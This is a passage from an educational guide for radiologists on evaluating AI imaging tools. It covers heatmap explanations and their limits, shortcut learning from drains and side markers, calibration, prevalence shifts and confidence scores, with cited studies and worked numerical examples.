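| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the heatmap methods tested, including Grad-CAM, only XRAI, which colours whole regions instead of single pixels, did better than the average map. That is a very low standard, because the average map contains no information about the individual patient. The networks trained to locate the finding did better than every heatmap method, so Arun and colleagues advise developers who want to show where something is to train a detection or segmentation model.

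XRAI then failed the randomisation test on both sets of images, while Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation also passed, apparently contradicting the 2018 result. The likely reason is that Arun and colleagues judged each method only after randomising the whole network, including the lowest layers.

The repeatability test compared heatmaps from the same network trained twice from different random starting points, on a scale where 1 means identical. The heatmap methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643, whereas two networks trained to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.976. Two models of the same design can therefore produce noticeably different heatmaps for the same radiograph, and the heatmaps may change when a vendor retrains its model. None of the eight heatmap methods passed every test.

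Location scores mean little unless we know how well radiologists would do on the same task. A Stanford team supplied that comparison with CheXlocalize, a collection of chest radiographs on which radiologists have outlined the findings. According to Qiu, two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others, working separately, drew a second set as the human benchmark. The team tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hottest point landed inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 66%, and was generally wider for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

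The Stanford results also show that an accurate model can produce an inaccurate heatmap. The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The comparison slightly favored the radiologists, because they knew which findings were present when they marked the images.

Some of the overlap between heatmaps and findings comes from anatomy. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a box in the middle of the chest will overlap it whether or not the model has detected anything. Qiu tested for this by moving the box derived from each heatmap elsewhere on the radiograph without changing its size. The standard was lenient, since a box counted as a match if it and the box marking the finding overlapped by a tenth of their combined area. A moved box met this standard for every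 enlarged heart. On the other seven findings, boxes from class activation mapping and Grad-CAM clearly beat the moved boxes on only two to four.

When radiologists took the same test on the Stanford images, they beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu drew and compared the boxes. The task is therefore possible, but the wide range shows how much such results depend on these choices. Vendors who report that a heatmap "overlapped the lesion in 60% of cases" should also report how often a box placed where that lesion usually appears would have done so.

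### Small changes to the image

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, asked whether a heatmap and a prediction change together, as they should if the map explains the prediction. They subtly altered 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images, then measured the correlation between the change in the model's prediction and the change in the map. Across seven heatmap methods, the highest correlation on the chest radiographs was 0.25 in the test of whether the maps were sensitive enough and 0.12 in the test of whether they were stable enough.

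Unlike most tests of this kind, the study also included a research prototype from a commercial vendor. Without knowing how the prototype worked inside, the researchers altered radiographs in a way that lowered its AUROC by 8.6% but left its heatmap unchanged. Anyone checking the map could not have told that the predictions were worse. Two radiologists shown 270 pairs of radiographs correctly identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time.

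These alterations were designed to cause errors, and ordinary noise or a change of scanner would seldom have the same effect. The result proves that a heatmap can stay the same while the prediction becomes wrong, but it does not show how often this happens in routine work.

### A test at new hospitals

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that heatmaps often highlighted the wrong place and could be inconsistent with the prediction. That left open whether radiologists could still use a heatmap to recognise that a particular flag is wrong, as vendors often suggest. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in a preprint of November 2026.

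The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A vision transformer is a newer kind of model that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The researchers tested both models on 25,554 other radiographs from the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model judged up to 12 findings on each radiograph and made 303,768 decisions.

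Both models ranked patients well, with average AUROCs of about 0.84 at the NIH. But as with the tools in the earlier worked examples, many of their flags were false: between 47% and 66%, depending on the model and the site. There were therefore many errors that a heatmap could reveal.

The researchers first repeated the comparison with radiologists on 520 findings from Stanford. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists scored 88.8%. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's map peaked inside the outline for 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening in those from Hanoi, and the transformer's map never peaked on a pneumothorax in the NIH images.

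They then needed a way to turn "the model is looking in a sensible place" into a number. Software outlined the region containing the lungs and heart, and they calculated how concentrated the heat was within it:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1. The convolutional network's typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67, about the same for correct and wrong flags.

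For each model, the researchers built an error detector from two measures of confidence. One was how far the score lay from the threshold, and the other was how closely the model's outputs agreed on a radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested both versions on the remaining patients and at the other sites. The table gives the AUROCs for telling the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones.

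| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Error detector using confidence | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| The same detector with enrichment added | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |

Adding the heatmap made almost no difference at the NIH and made the detector worse in Hanoi. Allowing for chance, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

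The harm in Hanoi arose because a pattern in the NIH data was reversed there. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right. The researchers think much of this difference came from the mix of findings, since common flags and typical errors varied between hospitals. A department could have discovered the reversal only by checking its own labelled cases. Even when the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, the heatmap did not help identify wrong flags, though it slightly improved the identification of missed findings at Stanford and, for the convolutional network, in Hanoi.

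Confidence was only modestly more useful than the heatmaps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. This fell to 42.1% among the more confident half of the flags and to 50.3% among the half with the most heat on the chest.

The heatmaps in this study passed the randomisation test, which means they depended on what the models had learned, but they still could not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. The toy network helps to explain why. A convolutional network flags a pneumothorax when it finds strong evidence for one, and Grad-CAM shows where that evidence is. If the network mistakes a skin fold on the chest for the edge of a collapsed lung, the map will be just as hot over the fold as over a real pneumothorax.

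Thresholds were a larger danger than bad explanations. The researchers set them on NIH patients and kept them unchanged at the other sites. For oedema, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 42.4% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 affected radiographs. The transformer flagged none. Both models' scores still distinguished patients with oedema from those without it reasonably well (AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76), so the threshold was the main fault, as in Grampian. The heatmap could not have helped, because a radiologist has no reason to inspect the map for a finding the tool did not flag.

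The study has limits that matter to buyers. The researchers trained the models themselves, and a commercial tool with better training data might produce better maps. Many NIH labels came from radiologists' reports, so some of the "wrong" flags in that data were probably real findings that the reports left out. Stanford contributed only 16 radiographs with a pneumothorax and 10 with a lung lesion.

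Enrichment is also a crude summary of a heatmap because it treats heat anywhere on the chest as sensible, even heat on the wrong lung. A radiologist would notice if the hot spot for a pneumothorax flag lay over the heart, but the enrichment score would not reflect the error. No radiologists read the maps in the study, so it cannot show whether they would have caught errors that the score did not detect. Its result is strongest as evidence against checking heatmaps automatically and against trusting a map merely because its heat falls on the chest.

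### Overlap with a lesion and faithfulness to the model

Most of the location tests above measured overlap, which is how well the hot area matches the finding. Overlap is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the map highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model's output, and no others.

If a model relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, a heatmap that highlights the drain is faithful to the model, even though it does not overlap the collapsed lung. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the lung overlaps well but hides the model's shortcut. With cells 4 cm wide, one hot spot may cover both the drain and the lung edge, so the radiologist can't tell which the model used.

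Testing a heatmap's faithfulness requires changing the image and running the model again, rather than measuring the map's overlap with a radiologist's outline. Qiu divided each radiograph into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, covered one square at a time with the image's average grey, and recorded how much the score changed. A faithful heatmap should be hottest over the squares that change the score most. Over 984 boxed findings and three types of network, the rank correlation between heat and score change was between 0.14 and 0.22 for class activation mapping and Grad-CAM, which is better than chance but weak.

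This may seem odd because a class activation map adds up exactly to the class score. One likely reason is that each cell in the last layer draws on pixels well outside its own square, so the map can show the evidence in the wrong place on the radiograph even when the total is right.

Qiu also built a new map by multiplying the class activation map by a second map, which shows where the radiograph looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. Boxes from the combined map met the lenient overlap standard for 64% of findings, against 53% for class activation mapping and 57% for Grad-CAM. But the combined map was the least faithful of the three on every network, because the second map had nothing to do with how the model reached its score. The gain in overlap also disappeared when Qiu changed the rule for drawing the boxes. A developer who changes a heatmap so that it marks more lesions may therefore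 make it a poorer guide to the model.

Faithfulness tests are also flawed, because their results depend on how researchers remove parts of an image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heatmap methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. They removed each image piece by piece, starting with the parts the heatmap marked as hottest, and tracked the model's confidence. With a more faithful map, confidence should fall faster and its average should be lower.

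| What replaced the removed parts | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Nothing (the model ignored those parts) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When black squares covered the removed parts, Grad-CAM was barely better than removing parts at random, and its variant HiResCAM was no better. When the researchers made the model ignore the removed parts instead, both methods clearly beat random removal. Black squares don't resemble anything in a real scan, so the model's confidence probably fell because the image looked unusual, regardless of which parts were missing. Qiu's grey squares may cause a milder version of the same problem.

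Poolpol and colleagues tested one transformer on 116 scans, and it classified only 57% of them correctly. They argue that the low accuracy matters less than it seems, because a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model. Even so, their results are a reason to ask for details when a vendor says its heatmap was tested for faithfulness. The vendor should be able to say how parts of the image were removed in the test and how well a random heatmap scored.

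## Checking the heatmap on a single case

Between patients, a radiologist can't test a heatmap's faithfulness, but can check it for obvious faults in under a minute and decide how much weight to give it.

### Five steps at the workstation

1. Read the image with the overlay switched off and form an opinion about the finding.
2. Find out what kind of overlay the tool is showing and which finding it refers to.
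3. Check what the colours mean.
4. Look for heat on side markers, tubes, wires and image borders, or on the wrong side of the body.
5. Switch the overlay off again and decide from the anatomy.

The radiograph of the man with sudden chest pain scored 0.62 for pneumothorax. The radiologist first reads it with the overlay off, looking for the thin line of the lung's edge and an area beyond it without lung markings, and decides on "present", "absent" or "unsure". The overlay stays off until then because it is hard to search both lungs with the same care after seeing a red patch over the top of one.

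A tool that scores a dozen findings can draw a heatmap for each, so the meaning of a hot spot depends on which finding the map is for. Heat over the heart is a warning sign on a map for pneumothorax but expected on a map for an enlarged heart. The kind of overlay matters too, because a misplaced box is an error, but a misplaced hot spot may accurately show which part of the image influenced the model's score.

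Red usually marks the most influential areas of a heatmap, but not always. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a mock-up heatmap in which dark blue marked the most important areas. Another overlay in the same survey used dark blue for the areas where the model was most certain. The surgeons gave the heatmap the lowest satisfaction score of the five aids they rated. One objected that it showed where the model was looking but not whether the model was confident.

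Heat on the wrong side may come from the model, or the software may have flipped or shifted the overlay. The radiologist should save the case either way. If the image alone leaves the diagnosis unsure, the man's symptoms and the danger of missing a pneumothorax are good reasons to order an ultrasound or CT, regardless of the heatmap.

Some products offer heatmaps from two methods, which may disagree. When they do, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, advises consulting the validation data, raising the disagreement with the vendor and making an independent judgement. It warns against picking the map that fits one's own impression, because that only confirms what one already believed.

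### What each kind of map permits the radiologist to conclude

In the same review, a map is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect. The output can be right or wrong whether or not the map is plausible.

| Map | Output | How this can happen | What the radiologist can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Right | The model responded to the finding, or to something close to it | The image confirms the finding; the map adds little |
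| Plausible | Wrong | The model took a skin fold for the edge of the lung | Reject the flag; the heat may show what misled the model |
| Implausible | Right | The model used a shortcut, or the map is a poor guide to the model | Report the finding and save the map as a possible sign of a shortcut |
| Implausible | Wrong | The model responded to a tube or a marker | Reject the flag and note what lay under the heat |

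The radiologist sees the map before knowing whether the output is right, and only the anatomy or a further test can settle that.

Even when the output is right and the map is plausible, the model may have relied partly on a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined radiographs that a model had correctly identified as showing COVID-19. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted relevant areas, often the lower lungs. A finer-grained method, applied to the same model, also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have had no reason to suspect that these features had influenced the model.

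Accurate models can also produce maps that radiologists reject. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a model that separated healthy from diseased muscle on MRI with an accuracy of about 95%. Seven radiologists judged five of its heatmaps. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the relevant muscles, and highlighted one side where they expected both. When the researchers blurred the hottest areas across the whole dataset, the model's output hardly changed on average, so the maps may have misrepresented what the model relied on as well as where the disease was. A radiologist who dismissed this model's outputs because of its maps would usually have rejected a correct result.

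*Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which a strange map accompanied a wrong output. A pneumothorax model gave false positives on radiographs with pigtail catheters, thin drains with a curled end. The heatmaps gave a useful clue to the cause of the error by highlighting the catheter tips and, in one patient, also a tube connected to a heart-lung support machine.

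An implausible heatmap is therefore a reason to look at the image again, both in the highlighted area and wherever the finding usually appears, but a plausible one does not confirm the finding. Implausible maps are also worth saving, because several similar ones may reveal a pattern that the department should report.

### The heatmap's appearance as a diagnostic test

A radiologist can treat the heatmap's appearance as a test of whether a flag is correct. The test's value depends on how often the map looks right for correct flags and how often it does for wrong ones. The illustrative figures below don't come from any product and assume 100 correct flags and 100 wrong ones.

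| | Weak test | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags whose map looks right | 70 | 90 |
| Wrong flags whose map looks right | 65 | 30 |
| Chance that a flag is correct if its map looks right | 52% | 75% |
| Chance that a flag is correct if its map looks wrong | 46% | about 13% |

In the first column, 135 maps look right and 70 of them belong to correct flags:

$$\frac{70}{70+65} \approx 52\%$$

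The map looked right for 70% of correct flags and 65% of incorrect ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70 divided by 0.65, or about 1.08. A map that looks right therefore barely changes the chance that the flag is correct, which was 50% beforehand. In the second column the ratio is 3, which would be useful.

When a finding is rare, a flag is still likely to be wrong even if a useful heatmap supports it. In the earlier example, where 1% of patients had the finding, about 8% of flags were correct. A plausible map with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to about 21%, and one with a ratio of 1.08 would raise it to about 9%.

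These calculations also assume that the map provides new information, but often it doesn't. A radiologist who sees a faint line at the top of the lung and thinks it is a pneumothorax will probably find heat over that line plausible. If they then become more confident because the map looks right, they have counted the line as evidence twice.

A department could measure these rates during its local test. A radiologist would first record an opinion on each flagged image, then rate the map without knowing the true diagnosis. The most useful result would be how well the ratings separate correct from wrong flags among the images that left the radiologist unsure. With 100 correct and 100 wrong flags, a difference between 70% and 65% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 13 percentage points either way. A test of this size couldn't distinguish the weak map from a worthless one, but it would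 easily detect a map as good as the one in the second column.

### Pneumonia and the hospital where the radiograph was taken

Researchers have learned more about shortcuts by comparing heatmaps across many patients than by checking a single case. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia on radiographs from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could score well by detecting where a radiograph came from.

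A network trained on radiographs from two hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new radiographs from the same hospitals. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network's AUROC fell to 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana, which it had not trained on.

To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on new radiographs from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Changing the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH made the network worse at detecting pneumonia, and the AUROC in Indiana fell to 0.641, but the same change raised the AUROC to 0.899 on new radiographs from the training hospitals.

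The heatmaps came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. On individual images, the hottest area was often the small metal marker that shows left or right, but the researchers had adjusted the heatmaps on those images to show only the strongest areas. Across 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 36 of the 49 grid cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the marker would therefore not have removed the shortcut, although a clinician who saw only one heatmap might have thought it could.

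Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department radiographs from its ward radiographs without error. Zech and colleagues found out why only when they looked through the images. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the PACS stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 and the side marker

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 models on positive radiographs from one source and negative radiographs from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

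The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted side markers, image edges and the diaphragm. A radiologist who happened to open one that highlighted the lungs could have felt reassured about the model.

The researchers then tested what the maps had suggested. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Putting the positive radiograph's marker on the negative one multiplied the odds the model gave for COVID-19 by about a million, far more than the random patches did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive radiographs, also raised the odds. These experiments used only a few images, but they showed directly that the model responded to the features the maps had highlighted.

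### Chest drains

Drains are a harder shortcut to remove because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain. It also cites a 13.2% drop in a model's sensitivity when researchers tested it on radiographs without drains.

More detailed labels on the training images seem to help. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, researchers tested models on 3,062 radiographs of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. Established models, trained on public images without marks showing where the pneumothorax was, reached an AUROC of at most 0.778. In some groups of patients, drains biased these models so much that they did no better than chance. A model trained on fewer images, but with the edge of the collapsed lung marked,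 reached 0.877 and was less biased by drains. The researchers also changed the model's design and the sources of its images, so the improvement can't be attributed to the marks alone.

The problem persists in newer kinds of model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text together. On NIH radiographs without a pneumothorax, MedCLIP's average confidence that there was one stayed below 0.25 but was higher when a drain was present. The researchers found this by comparing groups of patients, without needing a heatmap.

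### Why one case seldom reveals a shortcut

Suppose a tool reads radiographs of 1,000 patients without a pneumothorax, 100 of whom have a drain for another reason. It flags 40 of the 100 with a drain and 45 of the other 900. False flags are eight times as common in patients with a drain, which is strong evidence of a problem. But a radiologist who opens one false flag and sees heat near a drain can't tell whether the drain caused the flag, because the tool may have responded to a skin fold beside the drain.

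About 20 false flags in this group should be enough to show the pattern. If drains made no difference, about two of the 20 would be in patients with a drain, whereas at the rates above about nine would be. Chance alone would produce nine or more less than once in 10,000 times. The department can do this count even if the tool doesn't display heatmaps, though the maps may have suggested looking at drains.

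Counting cases can't always separate the effects of two features that occur together. The MedCLIP researchers' second dataset had only four pneumothorax cases with a drain, and the radiographs with drains also had an "R" marker in the corner. Patients with drains are also more likely to be on a ward with portable machines. To find out which feature matters, the developer has to change one feature at a time and rerun the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

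Finding shortcuts with heatmaps takes time because experts have to inspect large sets of them by hand (*RoentMod*, 2025). Software may take over part of this work. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent labelled the patterns that a model's internal features responded to across many radiographs. It found 24 features that closely matched a chest tube and others that matched ECG leads or text at the image border.

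Both methods may miss some shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can use cues that people can't see. If such a cue is spread across the lungs, the heatmap will highlight the lungs and look sensible.

### The dispute over explaining a single patient's result

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that explanation methods such as heatmaps can support decisions about individual patients. They accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but for one patient, a clinician usually can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition. For example, a highlighted area at the top of the left lung includes air, ribs and perhaps a drain, and the clinician has to guess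 why it was highlighted. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough internal and external validation, and caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply directly in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this criticism applies mostly to certain kinds of data. If a model that reads health records highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether it should matter. A pixel has no such meaning by itself. They concede most of the argument where heatmaps are concerned, acknowledging that when a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place.

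*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes another defence, which compares explanation methods to the ideal gas law. The law simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them, so a simplified account of a model might do the same. The comparison shows that an explanation need not be complete. But scientists trust the gas law because they have measured how closely it predicts real gases and know when it fails. Heatmaps have done much worse in comparable tests, and a radiologist usually can't tell which maps to trust.

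A misleading explanation may also do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Unlike Ghassemi and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. They point out that validation at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Their COVID-19 models could have used the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and other networks they trained could recognise both in images from elsewhere. Similarly, a model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax may pass a test at any hospital where most patients with the condition already have a drain.

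Their objection is a good reason for developers to examine many heatmaps. But their evidence came from collections of maps and from altering images, so it doesn't help a radiologist with a single map. Validation can also catch the drain shortcut if researchers report sensitivity separately for patients without drains. But someone has to think of drains first, and an odd heatmap that a radiologist saved may prompt them to.

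## Judging the confidence a tool states

Many tools print a confidence number beside each flag. When Chapagai and colleagues tested the model at new hospitals, its confidence was better than its heatmaps for identifying wrong flags, though only modestly. How much a radiologist can conclude from the number in a single case depends on what it measures and which patients the developer checked it on.

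### What the number may be

Suppose the screen shows "Pneumothorax 62".

| If 62 is | It means | What the vendor should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | 62% of patients with this score have a pneumothorax | A table of scores against confirmed diagnoses |
| A rank | The patient scored higher than 62% of a comparison group | Who was in the comparison group |
| A point on the vendor's own scale | Whatever the instructions say | The definition of each band |
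| A raw network output, rescaled | The model leans towards "present" | Often nothing more |

In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, a patient who ranks above 62% of the others is unremarkable, but one with a 62% probability of having it needs attention.

Raw outputs cause the most confusion because they look like probabilities. The raw output is the class score, *z*, which the software usually converts with this formula:

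$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A raw output of 0.49 becomes 0.62. The formula ensures that the result lies between 0 and 1, but not that 62% of patients with that score have a pneumothorax. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also distinguishes between the score, which indicates how strongly the model favours an answer, and the reliability of that answer.

The number's meaning may also be unclear. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* describes a test of three general-purpose models from 2024 on detecting fractures in children's wrist radiographs, with confidence given from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no". A 10 beside "no fracture" therefore probably meant a 10% chance of a fracture, but a reader could take it as low confidence in the answer.

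### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot compares a tool's scores with how often patients had the finding. Researchers group patients by score, then plot each group's average score along the bottom and the share who had the finding up the side. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the finding was less common than the scores implied. A nearly flat line means patients with high scores were barely more likely to have the finding than patients with low scores.

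Here are invented results for 1,000 patients:

| Score | Patients | Average score | Patients with the finding | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.08 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.92 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

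$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - s_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of patients in group *b*, *N* is the total, $o_b$ is the observed share and $s_b$ is the average score. For this table the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.10.

The ECE is only 0.10 because the 600 patients with low scores bring the average down. Among patients with high scores, the ones a radiologist would see flagged, the gap is 0.30. Most imaging tools look for uncommon findings, so this will happen often, and a buyer should ask for the whole calibration plot instead of the ECE alone.

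A perfect ECE doesn't make a tool useful either. In this table, 172 of the 1,000 patients have the finding. A tool that gave every patient a score of 0.172 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration and ranking are separate qualities, so a vendor should report both.

### Why networks can be confident and wrong

During training, software penalises the model for every score that falls short of the label. For an image labelled "pneumothorax present", the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the score, which is 0.105 for a score of 0.90, 0.010 for 0.99 and 0.001 for 0.999. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1. Some equally extreme scores on new images will be wrong, but these errors don't show up in training because the network has already fitted the training images.

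Developers can correct much of this after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw output by the same number, which the developer chooses using images kept out of training. A raw output of 4 gives a score of 0.98, but dividing it by 2 lowers the score to 0.88. This doesn't change how the scores rank the patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

Temperature scaling helps less with unfamiliar images, because the formula turns any raw output into a score, whether the image is a chest radiograph or a photograph of a dog. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six vision-language models on questions about brain MRI, and included 70 images that were ordinary photographs or random noise. The models appropriately declined to interpret these between 37% and 75% of the time. Unfamiliar images in a hospital, such as an image of a chest after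 major surgery or of an ordinary chest from a new scanner, are harder to spot than a photograph.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a score

Even a well-calibrated score is correct only for a group in which the disease is about as common as it was in the developer's test. Suppose a developer tests a tool on 500 patients with a disease and 500 without it. The tool gives a score of about 80% to 80 of the patients with the disease (16%) and 20 of those without it (4%). Of these 100 patients, 80% have the disease, so the score is well calibrated.

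Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 5% have the disease, 50 have it and 950 do not. If nothing else differs, 16% of those with the disease (8 patients) and 4% of those without it (38 patients) will score about 80%. Only 8 of these 46 patients have the disease, so a score of 80% in this clinic means a probability of about 17%.

The same correction in odds is

$$\text{local odds} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease locally}}{\text{odds of disease in the test set}}$$

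| Score, calibrated where 50% had the disease | Probability where 5% have it | Probability where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 84% | 50% |

The man with sudden chest pain had a score of 0.62. If the developer had calibrated the tool on a test set in which half the patients had a pneumothorax, that score would mean a probability of about 8% in a clinic where 5% of patients have one. But his symptoms make a pneumothorax more likely than in the average patient. If the radiologist put the probability at 20% before seeing the radiograph, the corrected figure would be about 29%.

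*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested this effect on 30 medical image classification tasks. Calibration error generally grew as the mix of classes moved away from the balanced set used in development, up to a ratio of ten to one.

Correcting the scores also changes which patients a given threshold flags. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on early oesophageal cancer, lists both recalibration and the decision rule as stages where a change in prevalence needs to be addressed. If a vendor corrected its scores for the 5% clinic but left the threshold at 0.50, the tool would flag only patients whose original score was at least 95%.

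The formula assumes that nothing else differs, which is a strong assumption. Disease in a screening clinic is often smaller or earlier than in a developer's test set, so fewer of the patients who have it will reach a high score. The formula then still gives too high a probability, and only local cases can show by how much.

### Checking a score on local cases

A department that has run a tool silently already has the scores. It can sort the patients into score bands, take a random sample from each band, and have someone who can't see the scores determine which patients had the finding, using CT or later records where possible.

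A department can safely sample patients by score band, because calibration concerns patients who share a score. Sampling by diagnosis distorts the result. If a department picks 100 patients with a pneumothorax and 100 without one, half the sample has the disease, and the observed share of patients with a pneumothorax at each score will be far too high.

Checking the highest band takes few patients. If the average score there is 92% and 12 of 20 sampled patients have the finding, the observed rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, which rules out 92%. Checking the lowest band takes more patients. One finding among 20 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 24%, whereas 10 among 200 narrows the range to about 3% to 9%.

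The department can then keep a short table next to the workstation ("a score above 80 means about 60% here"). It needs a separate table for each type of scanner if scores differ between scanners as much as they did in the Swiss mammography study. It also needs to repeat the check after each update.

### Using several predictions for one image

An ensemble is a group of networks that the developer trains separately, often from different random starting points. Suppose five networks score one radiograph 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, and another 0.15, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Both averages are 0.62, but the second patient's score would depend heavily on which network the developer kept if it kept only one. Monte Carlo dropout also produces a spread of scores, but from a single network, by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off.

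Neither method guarantees accuracy. Five networks trained on the same radiographs may all have learned to respond to chest drains, and they will then agree on the same mistake.

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and run the same model again. If a radiograph and its mirror image get very different scores, the score may be unreliable, because the finding is the same in both. Chapagai and colleagues included this check in their error detector. For their convolutional network, the check separated correct from wrong flags about as well as distance from the threshold did at Stanford, but less well than distance did at the other two sites.

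Distance from the threshold was more useful for finding missed disease than for spotting wrong flags. Among findings that the models had not flagged, this distance separated misses from correct negatives with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84. A display that hides the score when there is no flag therefore withholds information that could help clinicians find missed disease.

### Conformal prediction and abstention

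Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. It can work with any model that produces scores, but it needs separate labelled cases for calibration. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500.

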